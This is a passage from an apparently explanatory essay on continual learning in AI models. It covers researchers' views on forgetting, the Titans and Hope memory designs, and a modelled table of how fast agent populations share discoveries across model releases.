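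*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares external memory to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Large contexts, good search and better models might likewise provide the benefits of human memory by other means, though the essay expresses less confidence in this than the analogy suggests.

In September 2026 researchers still discussed continual learning as an open problem. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them for the most likely technical reason superintelligent AI might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra answered that continual learning might remain unsolved while models also generalised poorly from training to real work, but thought this unlikely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines expected bottlenecks wherever models have poor judgement or can't check their own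 work, so models that write far more code than a person don't make anyone 100 times more productive.

Charlie O'Neill of Baseten described a common argument that once an AI is even 0.1% better than people at AI research, developers could run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, which would overcome every other bottleneck. This argument holds only if the copies can build on one another's results. In the three-step example, a million agents that share nothing get no further than one agent. But AI research is a favourable case, because a company can let all its own agents read the same code, experiments and results.

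### Progress on forgetting

Part of the disagreement is about how close developers are to building models that learn by updating their weights. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network to a model. When the model reads something surprising, this network adjusts its own weights while the model's main weights stay frozen. Hope, a later design from the same researchers, updates different parts of a network at different speeds, so that some can learn quickly while others keep older knowledge.

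In one test, a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, it largely lost the first language when it learned the second. A version with three levels of Hope's memory scored nearly as well as when it learned one language alone. But the largest full Hope model had only 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work probably just makes models forget a little less.

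Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton and Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that an agent's knowledge will always need updating. They have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

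O'Neill sees a trade-off between keeping old knowledge and adding new knowledge. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese summary of the September conversation, reports O'Neill's view that fine-tuning and on-policy distillation both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of tiny updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights very little, but that also means it can't add much new knowledge. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers start again with a new one. Cook and colleagues saw something similar when their long-lived agents settled too early.

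None of these methods by itself passes a lesson to another copy. If every instance of Titans updated its own memory network, each would learn separately and be expensive to run. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects the first uses to be updates that a developer computes once and shares among many users, which would also reduce the cost.

### Between releases and across them

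Schulman observed that each new model catches up with people in some areas where the last one was weaker, so AI populations accumulate abilities across releases. Some of these abilities come from records of deployed instances and work they published, though it is hard to tell how much. Between releases, the weights stay the same and agents must rely on notes and stores.

The three-step discovery shows how much each kind of delay slows progress. Suppose agents run 100,000 short sessions evenly over a 90-day quarter, with the same one-in-1,000 chance for each step. They either share finds immediately or wait for a release at the end of the quarter. The table gives the average time until everyone has all three steps, for this number of sessions and for ten times as many.

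| What agents share | 100,000 sessions per quarter | 1,000,000 sessions per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, immediately | 2.7 days | 6.5 hours |
| 1%, immediately | 270 days | 27 days |
| Everything, at each release | 270 days | 270 days |
| 1%, at each release | 427 days | 270 days |
| Nothing | Never | Never |

When agents share immediately, ten times as many sessions make the discovery ten times faster, even at 1% sharing. When they have to wait for a release, extra sessions stop helping once some session is almost certain to find the next step within a quarter. The population then advances by one step per release, whether it has a million members or a billion.

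Private stores avoid some of the wait. If the 100,000 sessions belong to 1,000 companies of equal size, and each company shares everything internally, its agents can take several steps in one quarter. But each company has only 100 sessions per quarter, so the average company would need seven and a half years to finish. A few lucky ones would finish much sooner, but the other companies wouldn't learn what they had found.

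Releases may also become more frequent. According to 张, the three researchers expected the gap to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour, and considered continual learning solved only at that point. With hourly releases, the discovery would take about three days under full sharing, almost as little as with immediate sharing, but still about 270 days under 1% sharing. Faster retraining removes the wait, but it can't recover findings that contracts keep out of the training data or that training averages out.
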